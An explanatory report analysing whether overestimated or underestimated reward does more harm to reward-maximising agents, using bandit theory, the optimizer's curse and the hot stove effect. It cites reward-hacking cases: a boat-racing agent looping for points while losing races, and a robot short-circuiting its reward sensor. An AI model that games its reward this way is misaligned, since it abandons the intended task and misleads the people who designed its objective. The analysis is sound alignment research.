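# Optimistic and pessimistic errors in learned reward: which is more dangerous for a reward-maximising agent

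## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by giving its actions a numerical score, called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards whatever has scored well. The reward may come from a sensor, a human rater, a program that checks answers, or a second model that predicts what people will approve of. All of these sources make mistakes, scoring some bad outcomes well and some good outcomes badly. Whether the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful matters to anyone who builds such an agent, because guarding against one often means accepting more of the other.

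In *Hedonic asymmetries* (26 January 2020), Paul Christiano argued that one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. His essay is mostly about why great suffering seems easier to bring about than great happiness, but its central argument concerns a reinforcement learning agent and can be judged separately.

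### Christiano's argument and the replies

Christiano describes two errors. In a pessimistic error, the agent receives a very low reward although nothing bad happened. In an optimistic error, the reward is too high, either because the agent gets a high reward although nothing good happened or because it escapes a penalty although something bad did. The missing penalty is the easier of the two optimistic cases to overlook.

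He writes that pessimistic errors are "no big deal" provided that the wrongly penalised behaviours are reasonably rare and are not the only way to a good outcome. The agent avoids those behaviours and loses whatever they were worth. For example, if there are a hundred acceptable ways to do a job and the reward wrongly penalises three of them, the agent can still use the other ninety-seven.

He calls optimistic errors "catastrophic", even when they are "extremely rare initially". The word "initially" matters because a reward-maximising agent seeks out whatever gets high reward, so a behaviour that made up one action in a million before training can make up most of what the agent does afterwards. A pessimistic error becomes rarer, because the agent avoids the behaviour that triggers it. Two errors of equal size and equal starting frequency therefore end up with very different frequencies.

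Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe such a case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. An agent learning a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The agent settled on this loop although very few of the possible routes through the game contain it.

One commenter on Christiano's essay objected that the argument fails if the world is symmetric (roughly, if undeserved rewards and undeserved penalties fall on actions in the same pattern) and the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. When asked why, the commenter tried to reverse the argument, making optimistic errors minor and pessimistic ones catastrophic, and found that one step would not reverse. An agent seeks out overrated behaviours,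 and while it pursues an overrated but ordinary one, it misses the really good ones. So there might be an asymmetry for maximisers after all. How much harm it does is a separate question, because an agent that pursues an ordinary behaviour loses only the difference in value between that behaviour and the best one, and an agent that wrongly avoids the best one can lose the same amount.

If every reward is too high by the same amount, and a maximiser cannot change how long it collects rewards, the ranking of its options and its behaviour stay the same. Errors therefore do harm by differing across outcomes.

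Another objection was that the answer depends on how many ways there are to win and to lose. If there are few ways to succeed, both errors do harm. If there are many ways to win and a few disasters, optimism is worse, because the agent takes too little care to avoid the disasters. If there are many ways to win a little and few ways to win a lot, pessimism will probably make the agent miss the big wins. The commenter asked for an analysis of when an agent that settles for "good enough" would do better than one that maximises, given the same biased predictions.

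One commenter suggested that optimistic errors are more likely to trap an agent at a local optimum, an option better than its near neighbours but short of the best, because the reward keeps reinforcing the choice. Pessimistic errors would keep the agent from settling, though it would miss some opportunities. The commenter then wondered whether the dispute was really about how much an agent should explore. Answering that question requires some vocabulary.

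### A program that orders lunch

Suppose an office uses a program to order lunch. Each day it picks one of twenty restaurants, and the staff rate the meal from 0 to 10. The people who set the program up want the staff to eat well. A lunch's *true reward* is how good it really is by that standard. The *reward signal* is the rating the program receives. The *reward estimate* is the program's prediction of the reward from a restaurant, such as the average of its past ratings. An *optimistic error*, or overestimation, is an estimate or signal above the true reward, and a *pessimistic error*, or underestimation, is one below it.

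The rule by which the program chooses is its *policy*. If the best restaurant is worth 8 and the program orders from one worth 6, the *regret* for that day is 2: the true reward lost by not making the best available choice. Regret adds up over time, so for *T* days

regret = Σ (true reward of the best option − true reward of the option chosen), summed over days 1 to *T*.

The program cannot know which restaurant is best without ordering from several, and any of those orders may be a bad lunch. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes this as a trade-off between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far (*exploitation*) and trying others that might give higher rewards later (*exploration*). A *greedy* agent always takes the option with the highest current estimate and never explores deliberately.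 This can lead to *lock-in*, where the agent stays with a worse option indefinitely because it never gathers the evidence that would correct its estimates.

Designers sometimes adjust uncertain estimates on purpose. An optimistic design rule raises the estimates of little-tried options so that the agent tries them, while a pessimistic one lowers them so that the agent keeps to what it knows. Both are choices about how to act under uncertainty, and the adjustment normally shrinks as evidence comes in. For example, a program that follows an optimistic rule may order from an unknown restaurant even though no one has misjudged the food.

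Even without such a rule, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Feiler explains it in the Tuck School of Business article *Curb Your Enthusiasm*: the more we overestimate an alternative, the more likely we are to choose it. Even if the lunch program's twenty estimates were too high as often as too low, the restaurant at the top of the list would still tend to be worse than its estimate.

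Some agents do not always choose the option with the highest estimate. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose estimate is good enough, such as a restaurant estimated at 7 or above. A *quantiliser* picks at random from the best-looking fraction of a trusted set, such as the top quarter of the restaurants the staff have already approved. Everitt and colleagues think this randomness may protect an agent when good outcomes greatly outnumber those with a false signal. This is close to the commenter's point about how many ways there are to win.

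When language models are trained on tasks such as mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks answers right or wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is a *false positive*, which is an optimistic error, and rejecting a right answer is a *false negative*, which is a pessimistic error.

### A wrong estimate and a wrong signal

Under these definitions, an error can occur in either of two places, and the same error has different effects in each. The following example assumes that the lunch program is greedy and averages its ratings.

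| Error | How it could arise | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate too high | A middling restaurant happens to send a superb first meal | More orders bring accurate ratings, and the estimate falls |
| Estimate too low | The best restaurant happens to send a cold first meal | No more orders, so no ratings that could raise the estimate |
| Signal too high | A restaurant gives a voucher to anyone who rates it 10 | More orders bring more tens, and the estimate stays high |
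| Signal too low | A fault in the form records every rating of one restaurant as 0 | Any further order would bring back another 0 |

When the ratings are accurate, the program tests its overestimates by acting on them, but its underestimates can survive because it learns only about the lunches it orders. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but never how the patient would have responded to the others. They attribute the greedy agent's trouble to this partial feedback. The greedy policy would do well if the agent saw the reward of every option each round, not only the one it picked.

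More data averages out ordinary noise in a reward signal, but it does not correct the systematic errors that concern Everitt and colleagues. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns about the reward of a situation only by being in it, so all the robot's evidence about the shower comes from the broken sensor, and each visit confirms the false reading. Everitt and colleagues also describe the opposite case, which they call a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem. Every situation the agent can reach is worth nothing except one, and the signal reads zero there too. An agent that explores everything will pass through the only good outcome without recognising it. This is the exception Christiano made for penalties that fall on the only way to a good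 outcome.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that if there is no restriction on how the signal can differ from the true reward, no policy can guarantee a regret less than half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which the true rewards are reversed and the signal is distorted so that the agent observes the same numbers. A policy that does well in one world does badly in the other, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. To do better, the agent needs a further assumption or a source of information besides its own reward.

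Whether something is an estimate or a signal depends on the agent. When one model learns to predict human approval and a second model trains on those predictions, the first model's estimate is the second model's signal. Honest feedback could have corrected an error in the first model, but for the second model that error becomes part of what counts as success.

This distinction may explain some of the disagreement over Christiano's essay. He wrote about the rewards an agent receives, which are signals. His commenters wrote about "optimism bias" and "biased predictors", which suggests errors in an agent's estimates. A claim about errors in signals may not hold for errors in estimates, or vice versa.

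### Planning and habit

The effect of an error also depends on how the agent uses reward. One kind of agent, a planner, estimates the reward of many possible outcomes, searches among them, and takes the action that leads to the outcome with the highest estimate. An overestimate can misdirect a planner before the outcome has ever occurred, because the search may select an option that no one has tried.

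In another sort of agent, reward acts during training and leaves behind tendencies to behave in certain ways. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this usually describes deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). On his account, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the trained agent will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. How far this holds for language models is disputed. The boat agent could have ended up in the lagoon without representing its score at all, if it happened to circle and the points then made circling more likely.

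A loophole that never comes up in training, though, has no effect on an agent built out of habits. Suppose one action in a million earns an undeserved reward, and training consists of ten thousand actions, drawn at first more or less at random. The chance of the agent meeting that reward at least once is about one in a hundred. Rarity therefore gives this agent some protection, and how much depends on how long training runs and how widely the agent explores. Rarity doesn't protect a planner that can find the same action by searching through its estimates.

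### What "dangerous" could mean

Christiano's word "catastrophic" can reasonably mean several things. One is a high *average loss*, which is the agent's regret averaged over all the worlds it might face, weighted by how likely each is. Another is a high *worst-case loss*, the measure Everitt and colleagues use, which is the agent's highest regret in any of those worlds. The two measures can rank errors differently because a small chance of ruin barely changes the average loss but determines the worst-case loss.

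A third meaning is *loss that lasts*, which depends on how regret grows with the number of rounds. If regret grows in proportion to that number, the agent never recovers from its mistakes. If it grows more slowly, the loss per round shrinks towards zero and the agent in effect recovers.

In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, option 1 always gives a reward of ½, while option 2 gives 1 three times in four and otherwise 0, for an average of ¾. A greedy agent tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far. One time in four, option 2 gives 0 on its first trial. The agent then estimates its value as 0 and always chooses option 1. It loses an average of a quarter of a point per round, or 250 points over a thousand rounds. Averaged over all runs, this failure accounts for a loss of about 62 points.

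The error here is pessimistic and does little harm in any single round. An optimistic error could do far more harm in an afternoon, but the agent could see the result and correct the error by the next day, though this would not help if the damage was irreversible.

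## Theory: one choice among fixed estimates

Christiano's claim is easiest to test when the agent does no learning. The agent has a reward estimate for each option and makes one final choice, taking the option with the highest estimate. In this setting, it doesn't matter whether an error began in the signal or in the estimate, because no later feedback can correct or confirm it.

### A ceiling on regret

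Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on how much such an agent can lose. Write f(x) for the true reward of option x and f̂(x) for its estimate. Let x* be the option with the highest true reward, and x̂ the option with the highest estimate, which is the one the agent takes. According to their Theorem 1,

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + sup over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)].

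The left side is the regret. On a finite list, "inf" is the smallest value the expression takes across the options, and "sup" is the largest. The two quantities in the braces are how much worse option x is than the best one and how far its estimate falls below its true reward. This report calls the whole "inf" part the underestimation term and the "sup" part the overestimation term.

The proof is short. Pick any option x, then add and subtract its estimate and the estimate of the chosen option:

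f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no option has a higher estimate than x̂. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, so it cannot exceed the largest overestimate on the list. Dropping the middle bracket and replacing the last one therefore gives

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + sup over all options of (estimate − true reward).

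This holds for every x, including the x that makes the remaining bracket smallest. Splitting that bracket into [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] gives the theorem.

In the lunch program example, the best restaurant is worth 8, but the program estimates it at only 5. A second restaurant is worth 7.5 and has the highest estimate, 7. No estimate is more than 0.5 too high. The second restaurant is worth 0.5 less than the best and is underestimated by 0.5, so the underestimation term is 1. Adding the 0.5 limit on overestimation gives a maximum regret of 1.5. The actual regret is only 0.5, even though the program underestimates the best restaurant by 3, because the restaurant it chooses is nearly as good.

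If we add a restaurant that is worth 2 but has an estimate of 9, the program orders from it and loses 6, however accurate the other estimates are. The underestimation term is small if at least one reasonable option has an estimate that is not much too low, while the overestimation term is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Buckman and colleagues base their case for an asymmetry on this difference.

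The theorem also shows that a uniform error is harmless. Adding a constant *c* to every estimate lowers the underestimation term by *c* and raises the overestimation term by *c*, so the sum stays the same. Buckman and colleagues conclude that subtracting a large constant from every estimate makes the estimates pessimistic without changing what the agent does. But if every restaurant's estimate is 3 points too low except that of one bad restaurant, which is exactly right, the program behaves as if it had overrated the bad one by 3 points.

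### The worst case and the typical case

The theorem gives an upper bound on regret, and the actual regret can be far lower. Suppose the best restaurant is worth 8 and has an estimate of 8, while a poor one is worth 1 and has an estimate of 6. The overestimate of 5 counts toward the bound, but the program still orders from the best restaurant, so the regret is zero. An overestimate does harm only when it raises a worse option's estimate above the estimates of all better options.

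An exact version exists. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best result. They show that

regret = [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)] − [f̂(x̂) − f(x*)],

that is, the overestimate of the chosen option minus the amount by which its estimate exceeds the best true reward available. Replacing the chosen option's overestimate with the largest one on the list turns this identity into the theorem. Regret therefore reaches the ceiling exactly when the agent chooses the most overrated option. The simplest example has two options, worth 0 and 1, with an estimate of 1 for both. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of the worthless one, the regret and the ceiling both equal 1. (Buckman and colleagues use this example too, but their appendix breaks the tie the other way, which looks like a slip.)

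Some overestimates are harmless even when they change the choice. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that estimates each option by averaging a fixed set of past observations. For any reference option, a greedy agent's regret is, with high probability, at most the sum of three terms: how far the reference option falls short of the best, the largest plausible error in its estimate, and the largest plausible error in the estimate of any *worse* option. Errors about better options don't add to this bound, because an agent that picks one of those by mistake does better than if it had picked the reference option.

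Buckman and colleagues nevertheless expect real problems to come close to the worst case, because the set of possible policies is usually "pyramidal", with an enormous number of bad policies, many mediocre ones and a few good ones, and the data provide little information about most of them. Some of the poorly known policies will look much better than they are, and a policy picked for that reason will probably be one of the many bad ones. This seems right for long sequences of actions, since nearly all possible sequences of steering commands would run a car off the road, but it is less convincing for a list of twenty restaurants that somebody has already vetted. The theorem alone therefore doesn't settle Christiano's claim, which also depends on how many bad options there are and how their estimates go wrong.

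### The optimizer's curse

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the effect that Smith and Winkler named in one line:

f̂(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ f̂(x̂) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x*) − f(x*).

The left inequality holds because x* has the highest true reward, and the right one holds because x̂ has the highest estimate. The quantity at the far right is the error for x*, which is the same option however the estimates turn out, so this error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The chosen option's overestimate must therefore average zero or more.

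The size of the difference depends on the number of options. Suppose all N options have the same true reward and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all N errors fall below some value v is the chance that one does, raised to the power N. We can compute the average of the largest error from this.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the top option |
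| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The growth is slow, and each tenfold increase beyond ten adds less than one standard deviation, but it doesn't stop.

A large overestimate can occur without any regret. When all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed when it learns the true reward of its choice, but it has lost nothing by choosing it. Disappointment and regret can even move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true rewards of −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced their original disappointment figures, which were wrong. With Δ = 0, the average disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero. With Δ = 1, the disappointment falls to 0.54, but the agent picks a wrong option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 in reward each time it does. With Δ =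 3, it picks correctly 98% of the time and the disappointment nearly vanishes.

The curse causes regret when there are many bad options for every good one. Suppose one option is worth 3 and the agent knows this exactly, while the others are worth 0 and their estimates have a standard error of 1. The agent picks a worthless option about 1% of the time when there are 10 of them, 13% when there are 100, and 74% when there are 1,000. The individual estimates are equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger set is more likely to include one that is more than 3 too high.

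Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. This gives a more realistic forecast, but it changes the choice only if it moves some options more than others. When every estimate is equally noisy and every option has the same prior, the ranking stays the same. Berman and colleagues therefore recommend that a company use uncorrected averages if it only needs to pick the best version, and corrected ones if it also needs to know how much the winner is worth.

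### One error in a hundred

Normally distributed errors are frequent and mostly small, but Christiano had rare, large errors in mind. In a simple example of these, an agent chooses among 1,000 options, where good ones are worth 1 and bad ones 0. Each estimate has a 99% chance of being exactly right and a 1% chance of being off by 2, independently of the others. The errors are all optimistic in one version of the example and all pessimistic in the other.

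Suppose ten options are good. An optimistic error raises a bad option's estimate to 2, which is higher than the correct estimate of 1 for a good option. It raises a good option's estimate to 3, the highest possible. The agent therefore chooses badly if at least one of the 990 bad options gets an error, which is almost certain, and none of the ten good options does, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With pessimistic errors, the agent chooses badly only if all ten good options get an error, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

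In general, with G good options, B bad ones and an error probability of p, the chance of a bad choice is

- (1 − p)^G × [1 − (1 − p)^B] if the errors are optimistic, and
- p^G × [1 − p^B] if they are pessimistic.

| Good options | Bad options | Bad choice, optimistic errors | Bad choice, pessimistic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 999 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 990 | 90% | practically never |
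| 500 | 500 | 0.65% | practically never |
| 990 | 10 | 0.0005% | practically never |

With one good and one bad option, the two kinds of error are equally harmful. If 998 more bad options are added, the harm from optimistic errors grows a hundredfold, while the harm from pessimistic errors barely changes. Optimistic errors become worse only because overestimating any of the 999 bad options would mislead the agent, whereas the good option is the only one whose underestimation would.

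The loss from a single bad choice is 1 in every row, whichever kind of error caused it. The two errors therefore have the same worst-case loss and differ only in how often they do damage. The size of an error matters only in whether it is large enough to rank a bad option above a good one. If each error were 0.5 instead of 2, this could not happen in either version of the world, and neither kind would do any harm.

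Buckman and colleagues give an example that has the same arithmetic with more natural errors. One action pays off 99% of the time, and the agent has seen it tried 10,000 times. Another 999 actions each pay off 1% of the time, and the agent has seen each tried once. About ten of those single trials will have succeeded by luck, so those actions have perfect averages. The good action almost certainly has some failures in its 10,000 trials, so its average is slightly lower. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average will almost never take it.

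In the 1,000-option example, 99% of the estimates are exactly right, but the agent still chooses badly nine times in ten. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a maximising agent will do. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case in which a model fits its data well, but the treatment that looks best has an arbitrarily large predicted benefit and no real benefit. The optimisation moves the choice into a region with little data, where the model's errors hardly affect its measured accuracy.

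### Does a symmetric world make the errors equal?

In the 1,000-option example, optimistic and pessimistic errors have the same size and probability, and they affect good and bad options alike. Optimistic errors are still worse in the row with 500 good and 500 bad options, where the rewards are symmetric too. This counts against the suggestion, made by the commenter who objected to Christiano, that the argument fails for a maximiser in a suitably symmetric world.

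Swapping the good options for the bad ones does not reverse the verdict either. With ten good options and 990 bad ones, optimistic errors mislead the agent 90% of the time. With 990 good and ten bad, they mislead it about five times in a million, because some overrated good option nearly always comes out on top. Both errors have become negligible, but the pessimistic kind is still the smaller of the two. In fact it can never be the larger in this example as long as errors are less likely than not. Dividing the first formula by the second gives

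[(1 − p)/p]^(G − 1) × [1 + q + … + q^(B − 1)] / [1 + p + … + p^(B − 1)], where q = 1 − p.

Both factors are at least 1 whenever p is below one half, and both equal 1 when there is one good option and one bad.

The swap fails because it doesn't change how the agent chooses. A true mirror image would also require the agent to choose the option with the *lowest* estimate. A single underrated option could then ruin its choice, but nobody wants to build such an agent. However the rewards are arranged, a maximiser needs only one good option to keep the highest estimate, but it must not overrate any bad option enough to displace it.

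Xiao and colleagues find a similar effect of the number of options when they compare design rules. In their setting, a random subset of the options is very well observed and the rest have one observation each. One rule lowers the estimates of poorly observed options, deliberately introducing pessimistic errors, and the other raises them. The upper bound on regret is lower for the pessimistic rule with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of options. This minimum is one half for two options and 99.9% for a thousand. The result compares bounds rather than actual losses, although their simulations also favour the pessimistic rule. They also prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all have nearly the same worst-case guarantee, and that each can do much better than the others in some worlds. Pessimism therefore has the advantage here because it suits more of the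 possible worlds, and someone who knows which world the agent is in might reasonably choose a different rule.

### Few disasters, or few great successes

The same commenter proposed that optimism is the worse bias when there are many ways to win and a few disasters. In the last row of the table, ten bad options among 990 good ones do almost no harm because the good options are overrated too, and the agent usually picks one of them. The optimistic error that Christiano singled out, a missing penalty, can only affect options that should be penalised, so the last row does not rule out the commenter's proposal for errors of that kind.

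Suppose 990 options are safe and worth 1, and the other ten are shortcuts that each bring a benefit of 2 and do damage of 1,000. Each shortcut's estimate has a 1% chance of leaving out the damage, and all other estimates are right. The agent takes a shortcut whenever at least one estimate leaves out the damage, which happens with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The average regret is about 95. Pessimistic errors at the same rate would cause a loss only if they affected all 990 safe options at once. The commenter's verdict holds, and more strongly than you would expect from the number of bad options alone, because no good option here is overrated enough to be chosen over an overrated shortcut.

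Pessimistic errors can also be the more dangerous kind. Suppose one option is worth 100 and the other 999 are worth 1 each. An optimistic error adds 2 to an estimate, a pessimistic error reduces it to 0, and each occurs with a probability of 1%. An optimistic error raises an ordinary option's estimate only to 3, so the agent would still choose the best option even if all 999 ordinary options got one. A pessimistic error on the best option makes the agent choose an ordinary one and lose 99. This happens 1% of the time, so the average regret is about 1. All of that regret comes from pessimistic errors, as the commenter predicted for worlds with many small wins and few large ones.

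The reversal depends on the sizes of the errors in this example, because the pessimistic error that matters takes away 100 and the optimistic one adds only 2. If optimistic errors also had a size of 100, an ordinary option's estimate could reach 101, and the agent would miss the great option about 99% of the time. Even if only one ordinary option in 100,000 had its estimate raised by more than 99, the agent would miss the great option through these errors about as often as through the pessimistic ones, since any of the 999 ordinary options could have such an error.

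Unequal errors are still plausible. An investor who forecasts every unproven company's return from the average of past companies will be about right on the ordinary ones but will miss nearly all the value of an exceptional one. The forecasts never exceed the average, so no ordinary company looks exceptional. Underestimation does more harm when one option is far better than the rest, but it is the more dangerous error only when the estimator errs in this way.

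### Errors that strike all the good options together

The tiny probabilities in the pessimistic column of the table depend on the errors being independent. If the learned reward underestimates all ten good options for the same reason, having ten of them doesn't protect the agent.

Estimates often share an assumption, which gives them shared errors. These weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler mention a company that compares several plans for developing an oil field, all based on one estimate of how much oil is there. They also work out a case with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks one that is. If the errors always agree, the top estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. When the oil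 company compares plans for one field, an error about the oil shifts all their estimated values in the same direction and may do little harm. But the same error can rule out every good plan at once if the company is comparing that field with other investments.

If a single mistake affects all ten good options in the 1,000-option example, still with a probability of 1%, the chance that pessimistic errors mislead the agent rises from one in a hundred billion billion to one in a hundred. Optimistic errors then mislead it 99% of the time if errors among the 990 bad options remain independent. If the bad options also share a single mistake, each kind of error misleads the agent 0.99% of the time, exactly as with one good option and one bad. The risk therefore depends on how many independent mistakes are possible. If all 990 bad options are variations on one idea, judged by one criterion, they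 may be no more dangerous than a single bad option.

A shared error can also be systematic. Suppose the lunch program gives low estimates to any restaurant without online reviews, and all the good restaurants in the neighbourhood are small places that nobody has reviewed. It will then choose badly every time, even if it overrates none of them. In the theorem, this is the case in which the underestimation term is large whichever option one tries. Christiano excluded it by assuming that the wrongly penalised behaviours are not the only way to a good outcome. Unlike the case of the single great option, this case requires no exceptional reward and no very large error. The program only has to underrate the good restaurants by slightly more than their lead over the mediocre ones.

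## Theory: an agent that learns from what it tries

An agent that makes one final choice can't discover its errors in time to act on them. If it chooses repeatedly and sees the true reward each time, it can correct some of its errors, mostly overestimates. Pessimistic errors can then become more harmful than optimistic ones.

### Two equal errors with unequal costs

Suppose a greedy agent has a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an uncertain option that gives either 1 or 0. It tries the uncertain option once. After that, it chooses whichever option has the higher average reward so far, and it chooses the uncertain one if they tie.

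In one version of this problem, the uncertain option pays 1 with probability 0.7, so the agent should always take it. If the first trial fails, which happens 30% of the time, the agent switches to the safe option for good, as in Foster and Rakhlin's example, and earns 0.2 less per step on average.

In the other version, the uncertain option pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent should avoid it. If the first trial succeeds, which happens 30% of the time, the agent's estimate is 1, and it keeps choosing the option until failures outnumber successes. The lead of successes over failures starts at 1, has to reach −1, and falls by an average of 0.4 per trial (0.7 − 0.3), so this takes 2/0.4 = 5 more trials on average. Each trial loses an average of 0.2 in reward, so the error reduces total reward by about 1.

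Both errors have a size of 0.7 and a probability of 30%. If the agent made a single final choice after the first trial, either error would reduce its reward by 0.2. If it chooses repeatedly, the two errors have reduced its total reward equally after five steps, and after 1,000 steps the pessimistic error has reduced it by 200.

A good option can also have a bad run later. Counting bad runs at any point, the agent abandons the 0.7 option forever with probability 3/7, or about 43%, and loses an average of about 85 in reward over 1,000 steps. With the 0.3 option, the agent loses an average of 0.5, no matter how many steps it runs for.

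Some overestimates take much longer to correct. Suppose the uncertain option pays 0.6 in 99 trials out of 100 and loses 40 in the other, so it is worth only about 0.19 per trial. The agent will choose it for about 100 steps before the first loss, then almost always give it up. This mistake reduces the agent's total reward by about 31 on average. Until the first loss, the estimate leaves out a penalty that hasn't happened yet, which resembles the missing penalty that worried Christiano. Wrongly abandoning a good option still loses more reward after about 155 steps, provided the agent can carry on after the loss of 40.

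### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name refers to a cat that once jumped on a hot stove and, as Fujikawa puts it in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, "would never jump even on a cold stove". Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change. A learner with no dislike of risk can come to avoid risky options because variable rewards produce more bad first impressions, which it never revisits. New options suffer similarly if the learner needs practice to do well with them.

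They also found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly or less precisely. In the example above, a slow learner would not drop the 0.7 option after one failure, and an imprecise one would sometimes pick it by mistake and see it succeed.

The effect also occurs when a learner takes fewer samples of an option that looks bad, without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes such a learner. The option's rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it isn't. If the first two average +1, the ten new samples dilute them, and the expected final average is 1/6. If the first two average −1, there is only one new sample to dilute them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Across all possible first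 samples, the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below the true mean of 0.

Denrell proves that the same bias appears with any reward distribution whenever a higher first average leads to a larger second sample. The bias reverses if a lower first average leads to a larger second sample. For example, a food inspector who returns mainly to kitchens that did badly on the first visit will correct marks that were unfairly low but miss those that were unfairly high. The asymmetry comes from where the learner looks next, and agents that maximise reward look where the estimate is high, so their surviving errors tend to be pessimistic.

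A Bayesian learner, which gives small samples less weight, escapes the bias only on average. In Denrell's analysis, the mean belief across many such learners equals the mean of their prior. But when rewards and prior are both normally distributed, more than half of the learners end up with a belief below that mean, and a minority with high beliefs offsets them.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to several competing options. It shows that the average observed reward of every option, including the best one, is either too low in expectation or unbiased if two conditions hold. First, a better record never makes the agent less likely to choose an option, other things being equal. Second, when the agent passes over an option, that option's exact results don't affect which of the others it picks. Greedy agents and many agents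 that explore meet both conditions.

This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, by which the option at the top of the list tends to be overrated. A small case from Nie and colleagues shows how the two fit together. A greedy agent tries two options once each and then gives a third trial to the one with the better result, or to option 1 if they tie. Rewards are 0 or 1, with averages μ₁ and μ₂. The expected errors in the two averages after the third trial are

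−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂ for option 1, and −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁) for option 2.

With μ₁ = 0.7 and μ₂ = 0.5, these are −0.0525 and −0.0375, or −0.09 together. Before the third trial, each estimate was right on average, but the option about to be tried again was overrated by an average of 0.18. The extra trial halves that to 0.09. The total underestimation equals the overestimation that the third trial removed, because the errors balanced at first and the agent corrected only those in the option it tried again.

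### How often a greedy agent gets stuck

Economists studied permanent lock-in well before the hot stove effect was named. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to each of several prices. (A "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards.) He showed that if later income counts for less than present income, even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never learn how customers respond to each price. Theorists call this incomplete learning.

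Suppose a seller values each day's income 5% less than the previous day's. A gain of 0.2 per day forever is then worth 0.2/0.05 = 4 today. Suppose also that one trial of another price would show whether it is better. If the trial costs 0.2 when that price is worse and leads to a permanent gain of 0.2 per day when it is better, it is worthwhile only if the chance of the price being better exceeds about 5%. A seller who puts the chance at 3% is right not to try, even though in 3% of such cases this means being locked into the wrong price forever.

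A greedy agent gets stuck much more often than that. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that giving each option plenty of trials before becoming greedy is a weak remedy. The paper models customers who arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, and buy whichever looks better to them. Together, the customers behave like a greedy agent. Each product starts with N₀ reviews.

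Lock-in only requires the better product's average to start slightly below the worse product's true quality, and the worse product's average to stay above that starting average from then on. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at least of order 1/√N₀ when the products are close in quality, where N₀ is the number of early reviews of the better product. A hundred times as many early reviews may therefore reduce the risk only tenfold, whereas the risk would fall exponentially with N₀ if lock-in required all of those reviews to be bad. The risk does fall much faster once N₀ is large enough to reveal the difference in quality, but by then the early reviews have mostly shown which product is better. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) makes the related point that, for any fixed number of warm-up trials, there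 is some problem in which greedy choice afterwards produces regret that grows in proportion to time.

The customers who are stuck have no reason to notice it. They learn nothing new about the other product, and their estimate of the one they keep buying converges on its true quality, so their predictions would look very accurate when compared with outcomes.

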